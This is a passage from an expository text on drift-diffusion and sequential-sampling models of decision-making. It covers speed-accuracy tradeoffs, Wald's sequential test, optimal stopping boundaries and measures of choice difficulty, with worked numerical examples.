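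Researchers can also use the formula to infer changes in the boundary from accuracy, because the log odds of a correct answer are proportional to the boundary. If answers given after one second of deliberation are right 80% of the time and those given after two seconds are right 70% of the time, the log odds are 1.39 and 0.85, so the boundary has fallen by 39%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the drift or the noise, but it does assume that the drift is the same on every occasion.

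### Pooling easy and hard problems

Experimenters often have too few answers to any one problem, so they pool answers from many problems. Pooling adds a second kind of selection, because quick answers come disproportionately from easy problems. Fudenberg and colleagues' second theorem shows how this selection affects accuracy.

Suppose that the drift varies between problems with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Either option is equally likely to be the better one, and small differences are more common than large ones. If the tally reaches +b(t) at time t, Bayes' rule gives a new normal distribution for the drift, with

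mean = (b(t)/σ²) / (1/s² + t/σ²)

and

variance = 1 / (1/s² + t/σ²).

The tally and the time contain everything the path can reveal about the drift, so it makes no difference that the tally had not touched a boundary earlier. The answer is right if the drift really is positive. The probability of this depends on the mean divided by the standard deviation:

pooled accuracy at time t = Φ( (b(t)/σ²) / √(1/s² + t/σ²) ).

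The same reasoning applies to -b(t), so pooled accuracy rises, falls or stays constant with b(t)/√(1/s² + t/σ²). The denominator grows with time, so accuracy falls if the boundary is constant and can fall even if the boundary rises slowly.

Suppose each option sends its own independent signal with noise 1, and each option's value varies between problems with a standard deviation of 1. The tally is the difference between the two signals, so the variances add, giving σ² = 2 and s² = 2. With a constant boundary of 2, pooled accuracy at time t is Φ(√(2/(1 + t))).

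| Decision time | Expected drift towards the chosen option | Pooled accuracy with b = 2 | Boundary needed for 92% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 92% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 76% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 68% | 6.0 |

Accuracy on any single problem is still the same at every decision time, at 88% for a drift of 1 and 62% for a drift of 0.25. Pooled accuracy falls because most of the easy problems are decided early, so hard ones make up a growing share of those that remain. The last column supports Swensson's point about confidence, since the person would need three times as much net evidence to be as sure after eight seconds as at the start.

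Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether slower choices were less accurate, using the snack choices of Krajbich and colleagues' 39 students. For 12 students, the mean time differed significantly between correct and incorrect choices, and all 12 were quicker when they chose the higher-rated food. Seven students were slower on average when correct, but none of those differences was significant. If there were no real differences, about two students would show a significant difference at the 5% level, and not all in the same direction. The lack of a significant difference for the other 27 is weak evidence against a real one, because each student made only about 20 errors.

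These data do not show that the students lowered their boundaries, because the pairs of foods differed in difficulty and errors would therefore be slow even with a constant boundary. In *Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation*, a meta-analysis of similar choices, people took 108 milliseconds longer when they chose the lower-rated option, and most of these errors involved options with similar ratings.

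Mistakes in the ratings could add to the effect, because a sound but slow choice between two almost equally liked foods may count as an error. An experiment by Bhui, which Fudenberg and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. People judged whether more dots were moving left or right and were paid according to the number moving in the direction they chose, so one option was objectively better. Quicker decisions were again more accurate.

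Slower people can be more accurate, as in the red-and-blue dots task, even when slower answers are less accurate, as they are here. A cautious person may be slower and more accurate overall than a hasty one, although each is least accurate on their slowest answers. Plotting accuracy against response time for a whole group mixes the two patterns, so the curve could slope either way.

### Variation from one trial to the next

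Even when the stimulus is the same, the person may be attentive on one trial and distracted on the next. The standard diffusion model therefore lets the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary at random between trials.

Ratcliff's variation in drift makes errors slow for the same reason that pooling does. Suppose b = 1 and σ = 1, and the drift is 2 on half the trials and 0.5 on the other half. The person errs on 2% of the trials with a drift of 2, which take 0.48 seconds on average, and on 27% of the trials with a drift of 0.5, which take 0.92 seconds. About 94% of all errors come from the trials with the lower drift. The mean decision time is therefore 0.90 seconds for errors and 0.67 seconds for correct answers, even though errors and correct answers take equally long on average within each half.

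A starting point that varies has the opposite effect, making errors faster than correct answers. Swensson credits Laming with the idea that people sometimes begin to accumulate evidence before the stimulus appears, so noise has already moved the tally by then. Suppose the drift is always 0.5, the boundaries are at +1 and -1, and the tally starts at +0.5 on half the trials and -0.5 on the rest. About 84% of errors come from trials that started near the wrong boundary, where a little noise is enough to cross it. Correct answers are more evenly divided between the two starting points. The mean decision time is 0.63 seconds for errors and 0.74 seconds for correct answers.

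Together, these two kinds of variation can explain why, in Swensson's experiments, the same person's errors went from faster than his correct answers to slower as he became more careful. One participant's errors were 41 milliseconds faster than his correct answers when he hurried and got 19% wrong, but 167 milliseconds slower when he was careful and got about 3% wrong. Another participant's errors on the hardest rectangles were 125 milliseconds slower than his correct answers when he was careful, but on easier rectangles his errors were always faster. Swensson notes that Henmon's line comparisons from 1911 show both effects, with more errors among the fastest and slowest answers than among those in between.

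If the starting point and drift vary between trials, a boundary that stays constant during each decision is enough to explain this. Without that variation, the boundary would have to rise during hurried decisions and fall during careful ones. A head start of 0.5 matters a great deal when the boundary is 1 and much less when it is 4, so variation in the starting point has the larger effect when people hurry, and variation in drift has the larger effect when they are careful.

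Variable drift can also explain why some people's accuracy has a limit. On the hardest rectangles, one of Swensson's participants could not reduce his errors below 3%, even when he slowed to an average of 830 milliseconds and a single mistake was penalised as heavily as many seconds of delay. With a constant drift towards the right answer, a high enough boundary would remove almost all errors. But if drift varies between trials with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it points towards the wrong answer on about 2% of them, and waiting longer on those trials makes a mistake more likely. Swensson himself suggested that a viewer can extract only a limited amount of useful evidence from a stimulus, and should therefore settle for less evidence when nearing that limit.

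Other findings also suggest that a changing boundary is not the whole explanation. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, gave humans and rats the same moving-dots task. Among trials of equal difficulty, slower responses were less accurate in humans but more accurate in rats. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* (2022) argues that the two species may differ in which parts of the decision process vary between trials.

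Fast errors are also typical of tasks in which irrelevant information suggests the wrong answer, such as naming the middle letter in a row when the letters around it are associated with a different response. The standard model needs a variable starting point to reproduce these errors. According to *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (2026), a model designed for such tasks produces some fast errors without this variability, but usually too few.

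Most studies of time pressure compare only two levels, one favouring speed and the other accuracy. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (2021) examined many levels and found that the difference in response time between errors and correct answers follows a U-shaped curve across these levels. The standard model, even with its variation between trials, cannot produce this curve if time pressure changes only the boundary.

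### Is the variation real?

Critics regard variation between trials as a convenient way to make the model fit. Fudenberg and colleagues object that the extra parameters have no natural interpretation and do not follow from any theory of how people should learn. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that the model could fit practically any data if researchers could choose any distribution for the parameters. In practice researchers use a few fixed distributions, such as the normal, so the model can still fail to fit the data, but critics can fairly ask what the variation consists of.

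Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, analysed data from 132 people who studied lists of words and then said whether each test word was old or new. Correct answers were 253 milliseconds faster than errors for old words, but there was no clear difference for new words.

The researchers estimated the strength of the evidence on each trial from brain recordings and from facts about the word, such as how common it was, how long ago the person had studied it and whether they had already recalled it. If random variation in drift only reflects differences in evidence strength, it should be much smaller once the model includes these estimates. Simulations in which variable drift was the only cause of slow errors confirmed that the method could detect this.

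With the real data, the measured differences predicted speed and accuracy. For old words, they amounted to 81% of the variation in drift that the standard model had estimated. Yet fitting the data still required almost as much random variation as before. Sun and colleagues conclude that drift varies between trials but that something else also makes errors slow, and that the random-variation parameter absorbs its effect. Their possible explanations include boundaries that fall during the decision, noise that grows during it, and competition in which evidence for one answer suppresses evidence for the other.

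## How much evidence is worth its cost when the size of the stakes is known?

A higher boundary makes answers slower and more accurate, so the best boundary depends on how much is lost by waiting and by making a mistake. The best boundary is easiest to work out when the decision-maker knows how much better one option is, but not which one. For example, a viewer might know how strongly the dots are moving and that a wrong answer costs a dollar, but not whether the dots are moving left or right.

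In this known-difference model there are two possible states, equally likely at the start. In one the drift is +δ and the right answer is the one at +b. In the other the drift is -δ and the right answer is the one at -b. A wrong choice loses L compared with the right one, and each second of deliberation costs c, the flow cost. The decision-maker knows δ, σ, L and c, and wants to minimise

L × (probability of error) + c × (mean decision time).

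Non-decision time adds the same amount whatever the boundary, so we can ignore it here.

### Wald's test

Wald's inspector faces the same problem with separate observations. Suppose 10% of the items in a good batch are defective, and 30% in a bad one. A defective item is three times as likely in a bad batch, so finding one multiplies the odds that the batch is bad by 3. A sound item multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the inspector starts with even odds and stops when they reach 19 to 1 in either direction, no more than 5% of the decisions will be wrong. Three defective items in a row are enough to reject the batch, but it takes twelve sound ones in a row to accept it. Statisticians call this procedure the sequential probability ratio test.

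The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version. A path that ends at Z is exp(2δZ/σ²) times as likely if the drift is +δ as if it is -δ. Starting from even odds, therefore,

odds that the drift is positive = exp(2δZ/σ²).

The tally is thus proportional to the log odds, so a boundary at b stops the process when the odds reach a fixed level. Let k = 2δb/σ² be the log odds at the boundary. The probability of error is then 1/(1 + e^k), as in the formula for accuracy.

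Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no procedure can achieve error rates as low as the test's with fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The comparison includes procedures with a fixed number of observations and procedures whose decision limits change over time. With δ = σ = 1, a boundary of 1.34 gives an error rate of 6.4% and a mean decision time of 1.17 seconds. Someone who fixed the viewing time in advance would need 2.3 seconds for the same error rate, because they would keep watching after strong early evidence and would have to answer on time even if the evidence was still balanced.

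*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) uses this result to compare six models of two-choice decisions. Five of them are drift-diffusion models or reduce to one with suitable parameters, so they can reach the optimum. The sixth, the race model, takes longer to reach the same accuracy because it never compares the evidence for the two options.

### Why the boundary stays constant

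The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem gives the quickest way to reach a given accuracy, but not the accuracy to aim for. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) solved the problem with explicit costs by asking at each point whether another observation was worth its cost, given the current probabilities of the two states.

Suppose the viewer has watched for ten seconds and the tally is back at zero. The odds are even again, the dots are moving as strongly as before, a mistake still costs L, and another second still costs c. The ten seconds can't be recovered. The viewer therefore faces the same problem as at the start, and if it was worth starting to watch, it is worth continuing. Fudenberg and colleagues write that the agent disregards the signal and "essentially starts anew". The same argument applies to every other value of the tally.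 If it is best to stop at 1.34 after one second, it is also best after ten, so the boundary cannot depend on time.

The argument fails if the viewer doesn't know the size of the difference, because ten seconds of indecisive evidence would then suggest that the options are close.

We still need to show that there is a single upper boundary and a single lower one, rather than several separate ranges of values at which to stop. Let p be the probability that the drift is positive, and consider any plan for when to stop and what to choose. The plan has one expected cost if the drift is positive and another if it is negative. Its overall expected cost is a weighted average of the two, which is a straight line in p. The lowest cost that any plan can achieve at each p is given by the lowest of these lines, so its graph can only bend downwards, like an arch.

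Stopping now and choosing the option at +b is one of the plans, and its cost is L(1 - p), a straight line in p. The arch is therefore never above this line, and it touches the line at p = 1, where there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the arch also touches the line at p = 0.94. An arch cannot dip below the straight line between two of its points, so it must lie on the line all the way from 0.94 to 1. This means that if it is best to stop at one level of confidence, it is best to stop at every higher level too. The same reasoning gives the lower boundary.

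### The best height

With a constant boundary, finding the best one is a matter of minimising the total cost. In terms of k, the mean decision time from the earlier formula is (kσ²/(2δ²)) tanh(k/2), so the total is

L/(1 + e^k) + (cσ²/(2δ²)) k tanh(k/2).

As k rises, the expected loss from errors falls at the rate

L / (4 cosh²(k/2)),

and the expected cost of time rises at the rate

(cσ²/(2δ²)) [tanh(k/2) + k/(2 cosh²(k/2))].

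At the minimum these rates are equal. Multiplying both by 4 cosh²(k/2) and simplifying gives

e^k - e^(-k) + 2k = 2Lδ²/(cσ²).

The left side rises steadily from zero without limit, so there is exactly one solution, which has to be found numerically. According to Bogacz and colleagues, the psychologist Ward Edwards published an equivalent condition in 1965.

The tally moves towards the truth at an average rate of δ, and each unit of tally changes the log odds by 2δ/σ², so the log odds move towards the truth at an average rate of 2δ²/σ². The right side is this rate multiplied by the loss from a mistake and divided by the cost of time. Doubling the loss therefore has the same effect on the best boundary as halving the cost of time.

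With L = 1, c = 0.1 and δ = σ = 1, the solution is k = 2.69, which puts the boundary at 1.34. Suppose someone reaches +1.34 but, instead of answering, continues until the tally has either risen by another 0.1 or fallen to -1.34, where they would give the opposite answer. On average, continuing takes another 0.117 seconds and costs 0.0117. It reduces the probability of error from 6.4% to 5.3%, which is worth 0.0108, so it isn't quite worth doing.

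For someone at +1, carrying on until the tally reaches 1.1 or -1 has about the same cost, 0.0116, but the probability of error falls from 11.9% to 10.0%, which is worth 0.0190. Further evidence is therefore still worth its cost at that point. If we repeat the calculation at 1.34 for smaller and smaller rises, the value of further evidence and its cost become equal, which is the condition for the best boundary.

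Nearly all the value of further evidence comes from the rare occasions when it changes the answer. A person who considered only the next hundredth of a second of evidence would see almost no chance of that and would stop much too soon.

The condition also gives a short proof of the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem for this symmetric case. For any boundary b, some ratio of L to c makes b the best choice. If another procedure made no more errors and took less time on average over the two states, its total cost at that ratio would be lower, which is impossible. Wald and Wolfowitz used the same device, introducing costs only to rule out a better test.

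### Easy, hard and hopeless problems

In the next table, L = 1, c = 0.1 and σ = 1 throughout, and only the drift varies. The last two columns show the results if the person always uses the boundary that is best for a drift of 1.

| Drift δ | Best boundary | Errors | Mean decision time | Errors with b = 1.34 | Mean decision time with b = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.6% | 0.28 | 0.03% | 0.45 |
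| 1 | 1.34 | 6% | 1.17 | 6% | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 14% | 1.36 | 13% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 25% | 1.15 | 21% | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 45% | 0.25 | 37% | 1.76 |

Harder problems always take longer with the fixed boundary. With the best boundary, the mean time rises with difficulty to a peak of about 1.36 seconds and then falls, and a person spends about as long on a nearly hopeless problem as on a very easy one. Errors keep getting more common as problems get harder.

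At a drift of 0.2, the evidence is so weak that it takes a long time to improve much on a guess. A person who keeps the boundary at 1.34 loses 0.18 to time and an average of 0.37 to errors. The total of 0.55 is worse than the 0.50 they would lose by guessing immediately. The best boundary lowers the total to 0.475, a gain of only 0.025 over guessing. For weak drifts, the best boundary is close to Lδ/(4c) and the mean time is close to (Lδ/(4cσ))², so both approach zero as the drift does.

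*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. It measures a problem's complexity by the ratio of noise to drift, σ/δ. If the stopping rule does not adjust to complexity, response time rises with complexity. If the decision-maker observes the complexity beforehand and adjusts optimally, expected response time first rises and then falls as complexity increases. When evidence is weaker, reaching a given degree of certainty takes longer, so the person settles for less certainty. The first effect dominates among easy problems and the second among hard ones.

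An earlier draft, Gonçalves (2024), shows that decision time must both rise and fall as information becomes more expensive in a much wider range of models than drift-diffusion, if time is proportional to total spending on information. A person spends nothing on information when it is free or prohibitively expensive. Spending is positive at some price in between, so it must rise at some point and fall at another as the price increases. A single peak requires further assumptions about costs.

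These results support Echenique and Saito's point that the slowdown near indifference depends on not knowing how close the options are. In a choice between snacks, a small difference in value means both a weak drift and a small loss from choosing wrongly. If the chooser knew the difference, both would lower the best boundary. Choices would slow near indifference if the chooser set the boundary before seeing the pair, but not if they adjusted it optimally to a known difference.

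### Ability and effort

Different people can also be quick for opposite reasons. Students who hand in their exams early tend to be either very good or completely stuck. Gonçalves models this by letting people choose how hard to concentrate. More effort strengthens the drift but costs more per second, and the same effort costs an abler person less. In the solution, abler people exert more effort but incur the same cost per second, so greater ability has the same effect as a stronger drift.

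Suppose an abler person has twice the drift of a less able one on every problem, and both face the costs used above. On a hard problem where their drifts are 0.4 and 0.2, the abler person takes 0.87 seconds on average and errs 32% of the time, while the less able one stops and answers after 0.25 seconds on average and errs 45% of the time. On an easy problem where their drifts are 3 and 1.5, the abler person takes 0.28 seconds on average, the less able one takes 0.77, and the abler person still makes fewer errors. A researcher who assumed that the faster person was abler would rank them correctly on easy problems but wrongly on hard ones.

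Effort in this solution stays constant throughout a decision, whether the evidence is balanced or close to a boundary. Campbell, Gaitsgori and Groenewald (2025), in *A Sequential Testing Problem with Signal Control*, prove that constant effort is best for a wide range of costs, even though their observer can change the strength of the signal at any moment. Information arrives in proportion to the square of the signal's strength, so the best strength is the one with the lowest total cost per unit of information. That cost does not depend on what the observer currently believes, so the best strength does not change as evidence comes in. The two stopping thresholds are also constant.

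However, there may be no best signal strength. If the cost of a signal rises only in proportion to its strength, a stronger signal always gives more information for the same cost, so the observer would want the signal to be as strong as possible.

### Maximising reward per unit of time

Many experiments do not charge for time. Participants instead make as many decisions as they can in a fixed period, so time spent on one decision costs them the rewards they could have earned from later ones. Bogacz and colleagues analyse the reward rate, the average reward per unit of time over the whole series, including the waits. If a correct answer earns one unit and an error earns nothing,

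reward rate = (1 - E)/(T + D),

where E is the probability of error, T is the mean decision time and D is the rest of each trial, made up of non-decision time and the wait for the next stimulus.

Maximising the reward rate is the same as minimising the average time per correct answer, (T + D)/(1 - E). In terms of k, this is

(kσ²/(2δ²))(1 - e^(-k)) + D(1 + e^(-k)),

and setting its rate of change to zero gives

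e^k + k - 1 = 2Dδ²/σ².

For δ = σ = 1 and D = 2 seconds, the best boundary is 0.65. The person decides in 0.37 seconds on average, is right 79% of the time and earns 0.331 units per second. With a boundary of 1.34, they would be right 94% of the time but earn only 0.295 per second, and they would earn 0.25 by guessing at once. If D is 10 seconds, the best boundary rises to 1.45 and accuracy to 95%, because each error now wastes much more waiting time.

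The earlier condition gives the same boundary if we set L = 1 and replace the flow cost c with the maximum reward rate. In the example, the person gives up 0.331 units for each second of deliberation, because that is what they would otherwise earn in that time. Unlike a fixed c, this rate depends on the task and falls when the waits between trials are longer.

Some experimenters add an extra delay after an error. The best boundary then depends only on the sum of this delay and D. Bogacz and his co-authors point out that a two-second wait after every answer should therefore produce the same speed and accuracy as a half-second wait after every answer plus an extra 1.5 seconds after errors.

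Researchers usually don't know a participant's drift or noise, but they can eliminate both from the equations. What remains is a relation between errors and decision time that holds for anyone who maximises the reward rate. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* writes it as

T/D = 1 / [1/(E ln((1 - E)/E)) + 1/(1 - 2E)].

(With an extra delay after errors, D includes that delay.)

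| Error rate | Best mean decision time, as a share of D |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 9% |
| 45% | 5% |

This is the optimal performance curve. It has the same shape as Gonçalves's result, with little time spent on problems that are very easy or nearly hopeless. Deliberation should be longest at an error rate of about 17%, where it should take only about 19% as long as the rest of the trial. With a D of two seconds, that is less than 0.4 seconds per decision.

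Because the curve has no adjustable parameters, it is a demanding benchmark for experiments. To compare a participant with it, an experimenter needs only the participant's error rate, mean decision time and the timing of the trials. People above the curve deliberate for too long to maximise their reward rate, but they may have a different aim. Bogacz and colleagues derive higher curves for people who dislike errors for their own sake, though these curves need an extra parameter for the strength of that dislike.

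The single curve also requires the task to meet three conditions listed in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*: the strength of the evidence must stay the same within each trial and throughout a block of trials, both answers must be equally likely to be correct, and people must be free to take as long as they like. An experiment that mixes easy and hard trials at random does not meet the first condition.

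### Choosing between sources of evidence

So far the decision-maker has had only one source of evidence. Often they can choose between sources, for example between many mediocre opinions and a few excellent ones. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the better source can depend on whether the decision-maker can choose when to stop gathering evidence.

In one example, someone has to find out which of two states is true and can buy labels from one of two pools. Each label from the crowd pool is right with probability 0.75. A label from the expert pool is blank nine times out of ten, but otherwise it is right with probability 0.999. If the person has to buy exactly twenty labels, the crowd pool is better, with an error rate of 0.9% against 6.1% for the expert pool. The expert pool does worse because there is a 12% chance that all twenty labels are blank,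 which leaves the person to guess.

If the person can stop at any time and buys twenty labels on average, the expert pool is better, with an error rate of 0.0005% against 0.0017% for the crowd pool. A run of blanks no longer forces a guess, because the person can keep buying and offset the extra labels by stopping early when expert labels arrive quickly. The best rule is to stop when one answer leads by about ten labels in the crowd pool, or by about two expert labels in the expert pool.

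For someone who can choose when to stop, the important quantity is the average amount by which each observation moves the log odds towards the truth, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A correct crowd label moves the log odds by ln 3, or 1.10, towards the truth, and an incorrect one moves them as far away from it, so the average is 0.55. An expert label moves them by 6.91, but only one label in ten comes from an expert, so the average is 0.69.

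Li and Liu prove that, ties aside, one source is better than another for every decision once the budget is large enough if and only if its divergence is larger for every pair of states, in both directions. Direction matters because a source can be good at showing that a patient is ill but poor at showing that one is healthy. A similar result holds when the cost per observation is low enough. Neither result applies to decisions based on only a few observations, where the size of the steps still matters.

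In the drift-diffusion model, the corresponding quantity is 2δ²/σ², the rate that appears in the condition for the best boundary. Evidence in this model arrives continuously rather than in jumps, so the source with the higher δ/σ is better whether or not the person can choose when to stop.

### How to measure difficulty

Response time is a poor measure of difficulty if people adjust their boundaries, because they then spend about as long on a nearly hopeless problem (0.25 seconds) as on a very easy one (0.28 seconds). When researchers know the right answers, they can use error rates instead. But *A robust measure of complexity* (2025) objects that accuracy also depends on effort, which depends on the reward, so the ranking of tasks by accuracy can change with the reward. For example, one task might give a useful hint at once and nothing more, while another takes an hour's calculation but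 then gives certainty. People will do better on the first for a dollar and on the second for a thousand dollars. Such reversals cannot happen in the known-difference model, because a larger L raises the right side of the boundary condition by the same proportion for every task.

Researchers often don't know which choice is right, for example when the best insurance plan depends on private information about someone's health. For these cases, Gonçalves proposes paying people a little extra for choosing a particular option and measuring how much more often they choose it. The theory predicts a larger increase in more complex problems and among less able people.

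In the example with L = 1 and c = 0.1, suppose each option is the better one half the time, so people choose each of them 50% of the time, and the researcher then adds a bonus of 0.05 to one option. The bonus shifts both boundaries, but they remain constant because the difference between the options can still take only two values. The share choosing that option rises by about 25 percentage points at a drift of 0.2, 3.3 points at a drift of 0.5, 0.5 points at a drift of 1 and only 0.03 points at a drift of 3. The effect of the bonus therefore clearly distinguishes the nearly hopeless problem from the very easy one, although their response times are almost the same. A small bonus is often enough to change the choice when the problem is hard, because people stop with odds close to even, but it rarely matters when the problem is easy, because they are nearly certain before they stop.

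*Revealed Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2025) reports an experiment that directly varied the complexity of tasks. As the tasks became more complex, participants performed worse and responded more to subsidies. Almost any theory would predict the worse performance, but the response to subsidies is more informative. If people simply added random errors to the value of each option, a bonus would eventually have less effect as the errors grew, because they would outweigh it.

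The method requires the problems being compared to have the same stakes. A one-cent bonus matters less when a mistake costs ten dollars than when it costs one dollar, and people also collect more evidence when a mistake costs more. Both effects make the high-stakes problem look simpler than it is. When researchers compare groups rather than individuals, the groups must also have the same mix of preferences.

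Other researchers measure difficulty by people's stated confidence or by how inconsistently they choose. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures with what it calls understanding, the expected value of the choices a person makes with the information they have. The researchers prove that, in general, how two situations rank on any two of the three measures does not determine how they rank on the third.

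Every mistake counts equally in measures of confidence and consistency, but measures of understanding weight mistakes by their cost. Suppose that choosing the wrong insurance plan costs $10 in nine cases out of ten and $1,000 in the tenth. One brochure always reveals the better plan in the $10 cases but leaves people guessing in the $1,000 case. Its readers choose correctly 95% of the time and lose $50 on average. Another brochure always reveals the better plan in the $1,000 case but leaves people guessing in the $10 cases. Its readers choose correctly only 55% of the time and are rightly less confident, but they lose $4.50 on average.

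This problem does not arise in the known-difference model, because every mistake is equally bad. Chambers and his co-authors show that confidence and understanding always agree in tasks that pay only for being correct, such as the usual experiments with moving dots. They warn against applying this result to economic choices, and suggest asking instead how much a person would have to be paid to switch to the other option. If researchers can measure that payment in units of utility, it ranks situations in the same order as understanding does.

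## Should less evidence be required as time passes?

In the known-difference model, the best boundary is constant because the decision-maker learns nothing useful from an inconclusive wait. But if someone choosing between two lunches still favours neither after ten seconds of thought, the two are probably about equally good, and it hardly matters which one the person picks.

Further evidence is more valuable when a person doubts which option is better, because it may change the choice. It becomes less valuable as the person learns that the options are nearly equal, because a mistake would matter little. Someone who knows the size of the difference in advance may still doubt which option is better, but can't learn that the two are closer than expected. When a person is unsure of both the size of the difference and which option is better, the best rule for when to stop usually becomes more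 lenient as time passes, although the boundary on the tally of evidence doesn't always fall.

### The uncertain-difference model

Fudenberg and colleagues work out the best rule for someone who knows neither which option is better nor by how much. At the start, the person regards the values of x and y as independent draws from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation s. While deliberating, they receive a signal about each option that drifts at a rate equal to the option's value, with noise a. They incur the flow cost c until they choose, and then receive the value of the chosen option.

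The tally Z is the signal for x minus the signal for y. Its drift δ is the difference in value, and its noise satisfies σ² = 2a². (Here s describes a single option, so the prior variance of the difference is 2s².) If the tally stands at Z after time t, the formulas used earlier for pooling easy and hard problems become

expected difference in value = Z/(t + a²/s²)

and

variance of the difference = 2a²/(t + a²/s²).

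The prior therefore has the same effect as a²/s² extra seconds of perfectly balanced evidence. The variance shrinks at the same rate regardless of the signals.

The best rule is to stop when the expected difference, in either direction, reaches a threshold. Fudenberg and his co-authors prove that this threshold falls steadily over time and approaches zero.

### Why the threshold falls to zero

One reason is that each new second of evidence changes beliefs less, because the person is averaging it with more earlier evidence. With s = a = 1, the standard deviation of the change in the expected difference is 1 for the first second, 0.13 for the tenth and 0.07 for the twentieth.

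The other reason is that a long wait without a decision suggests the options are close in value. Suppose the tally is at zero and somebody offers to reveal the true values. With s = a = 1, this information would be worth 0.56 at the start, 0.25 after four seconds, 0.18 after nine and 0.13 after nineteen. If c = 0.1, a person at nineteen seconds should wait at most 1.3 more seconds for it, and ordinary deliberation would reveal only a small part of it in that time. In the known-difference model with L = 1, the same information would be worth 0.5 whenever the tally was at zero, however much time had passed.

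The threshold has to fall to zero over time. If it stayed above some positive level, a person choosing between two almost equal options might never reach it and would keep gathering evidence forever.

A short calculation gives the boundary late in a decision. Suppose the tally is at zero and the person plans to wait until it reaches +b or -b. When the drift is close to zero, the mean wait is about b²/σ², or b²/(2a²). At the end of it, the expected difference is b/(t + a²/s²), and choosing the option that looks better gains half of this compared with tossing a coin. The net gain from waiting is therefore

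b/(2(t + a²/s²)) - cb²/(2a²),

which is greatest when

b = 1/(2c(1/s² + t/a²)).

This ignores the change in t during the wait, which matters little once the wait is short compared with the time already spent. Fudenberg and colleagues adapt a result by the statistician Bather to prove that the formula becomes accurate as t grows.

With c = 0.1 and s = a = 1, it gives the following values.

| Time in seconds | Boundary on the tally | Expected difference at the boundary | Probability of having chosen the better option |
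|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 62% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 54% |
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 52% |

Someone still undecided after nineteen seconds should choose almost at random. But even between two equally good options, only a few per cent of decisions would last four seconds. The formula is inaccurate early in the decision, when most people would choose. It gives a boundary of 5 at time zero, whereas a numerical approximation to the exact solution gives about 1.8.

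### Why the boundary on the tally can rise first

The boundary on the tally equals t + a²/s² times the threshold for the expected difference. As time passes, the threshold falls and the multiplier grows, so the boundary can rise or fall.

When the prior is wide, the best boundary on the tally rises at first and then falls. Suppose s = 3, with a and c unchanged. The person thinks large differences are likely, so a tally of 1.3 in the first instant would lead them to expect a difference of almost 12. After 0.7 seconds, the same tally would lead them to expect a difference of only 1.6. The best boundary rises from about 1.3 at the start to about 1.8 after 0.7 seconds, then falls to about 0.5 after nine seconds.

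Fudenberg and his co-authors find the same shape with a = 2, s = 1.8 and c = 0.02, and warn against choosing a formula for the boundary just because it looks intuitive. Conditional accuracy on any single problem rises while the boundary rises. But if problems follow the prior, accuracy pooled across problems never rises with decision time, because the best boundary does not rise fast enough to offset the growing share of hard problems.

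A constant boundary also becomes more lenient in one sense, because the same tally implies a smaller difference between the options the longer it took to reach. So whether a person requires less evidence as time passes depends on whether we measure evidence by the tally or by what the tally implies about the options.

### Cost, prior spread and noise

A higher flow cost never raises the boundary, so the person decides sooner. Late in the decision, doubling the flow cost halves the boundary. When the flow cost is very high, the boundary is almost constant over the time a decision usually takes. With c = 2 and s = a = 1, the boundary starts near 0.25, and a choice between close options takes about 0.03 seconds on average, during which the boundary falls by only about 3%.

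A narrower prior has the same effect on the boundary as time already spent deliberating. If s is 0.5 rather than 1, with a = 1, the prior is equivalent to four seconds of balanced evidence instead of one, so the boundary starts where it would have been after three seconds with the wider prior. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example that people expect houses to differ more in value than lunches do, so they should usually deliberate longer over two houses than over two lunches, even if the true difference is the same.

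Noise slows learning, so after a given time a person with noisier signals has more left to learn. Late in the decision the boundary is proportional to a², so doubling the noise quadruples it. But when the penalty for delay is high, a person should immediately choose the option they already favour if its expected advantage exceeds about s⁴/(2ca²). This limit falls as the noise grows, so noise can also make deliberation not worth starting.

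In the model, the person learns about both options at the same rate. If they can divide their attention freely, and each signal becomes more informative in proportion to the attention it gets, equal attention is best from the start. With s = a = 1, the variance of the difference between the options' values is 0.4 after four seconds of equal attention. It would be 1.11 if the person spent all four seconds on one option, because they would have learned nothing about the other. A person who has already neglected one option may do better to look at that one.

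### Chernoff's regret problem

The same rule solves a problem that the statistician Herman Chernoff posed in 1961. The task is to decide whether an unknown average is positive or negative while minimizing the sum of the cost of the observations and the expected regret. Regret is how much better the best option is than the chosen one.

Suppose the options are worth 10 and 7, each second spent deciding subtracts 0.1, and the person chooses the worse option after two seconds. Their net reward is 7 minus 0.2, or 6.8. Their regret is 3, and adding the 0.2 for time gives a total loss of 3.2. The net reward and the total loss add up to 10, the value of the best option. The person cannot change that value, so maximizing the average net reward is the same as minimizing the average total loss.

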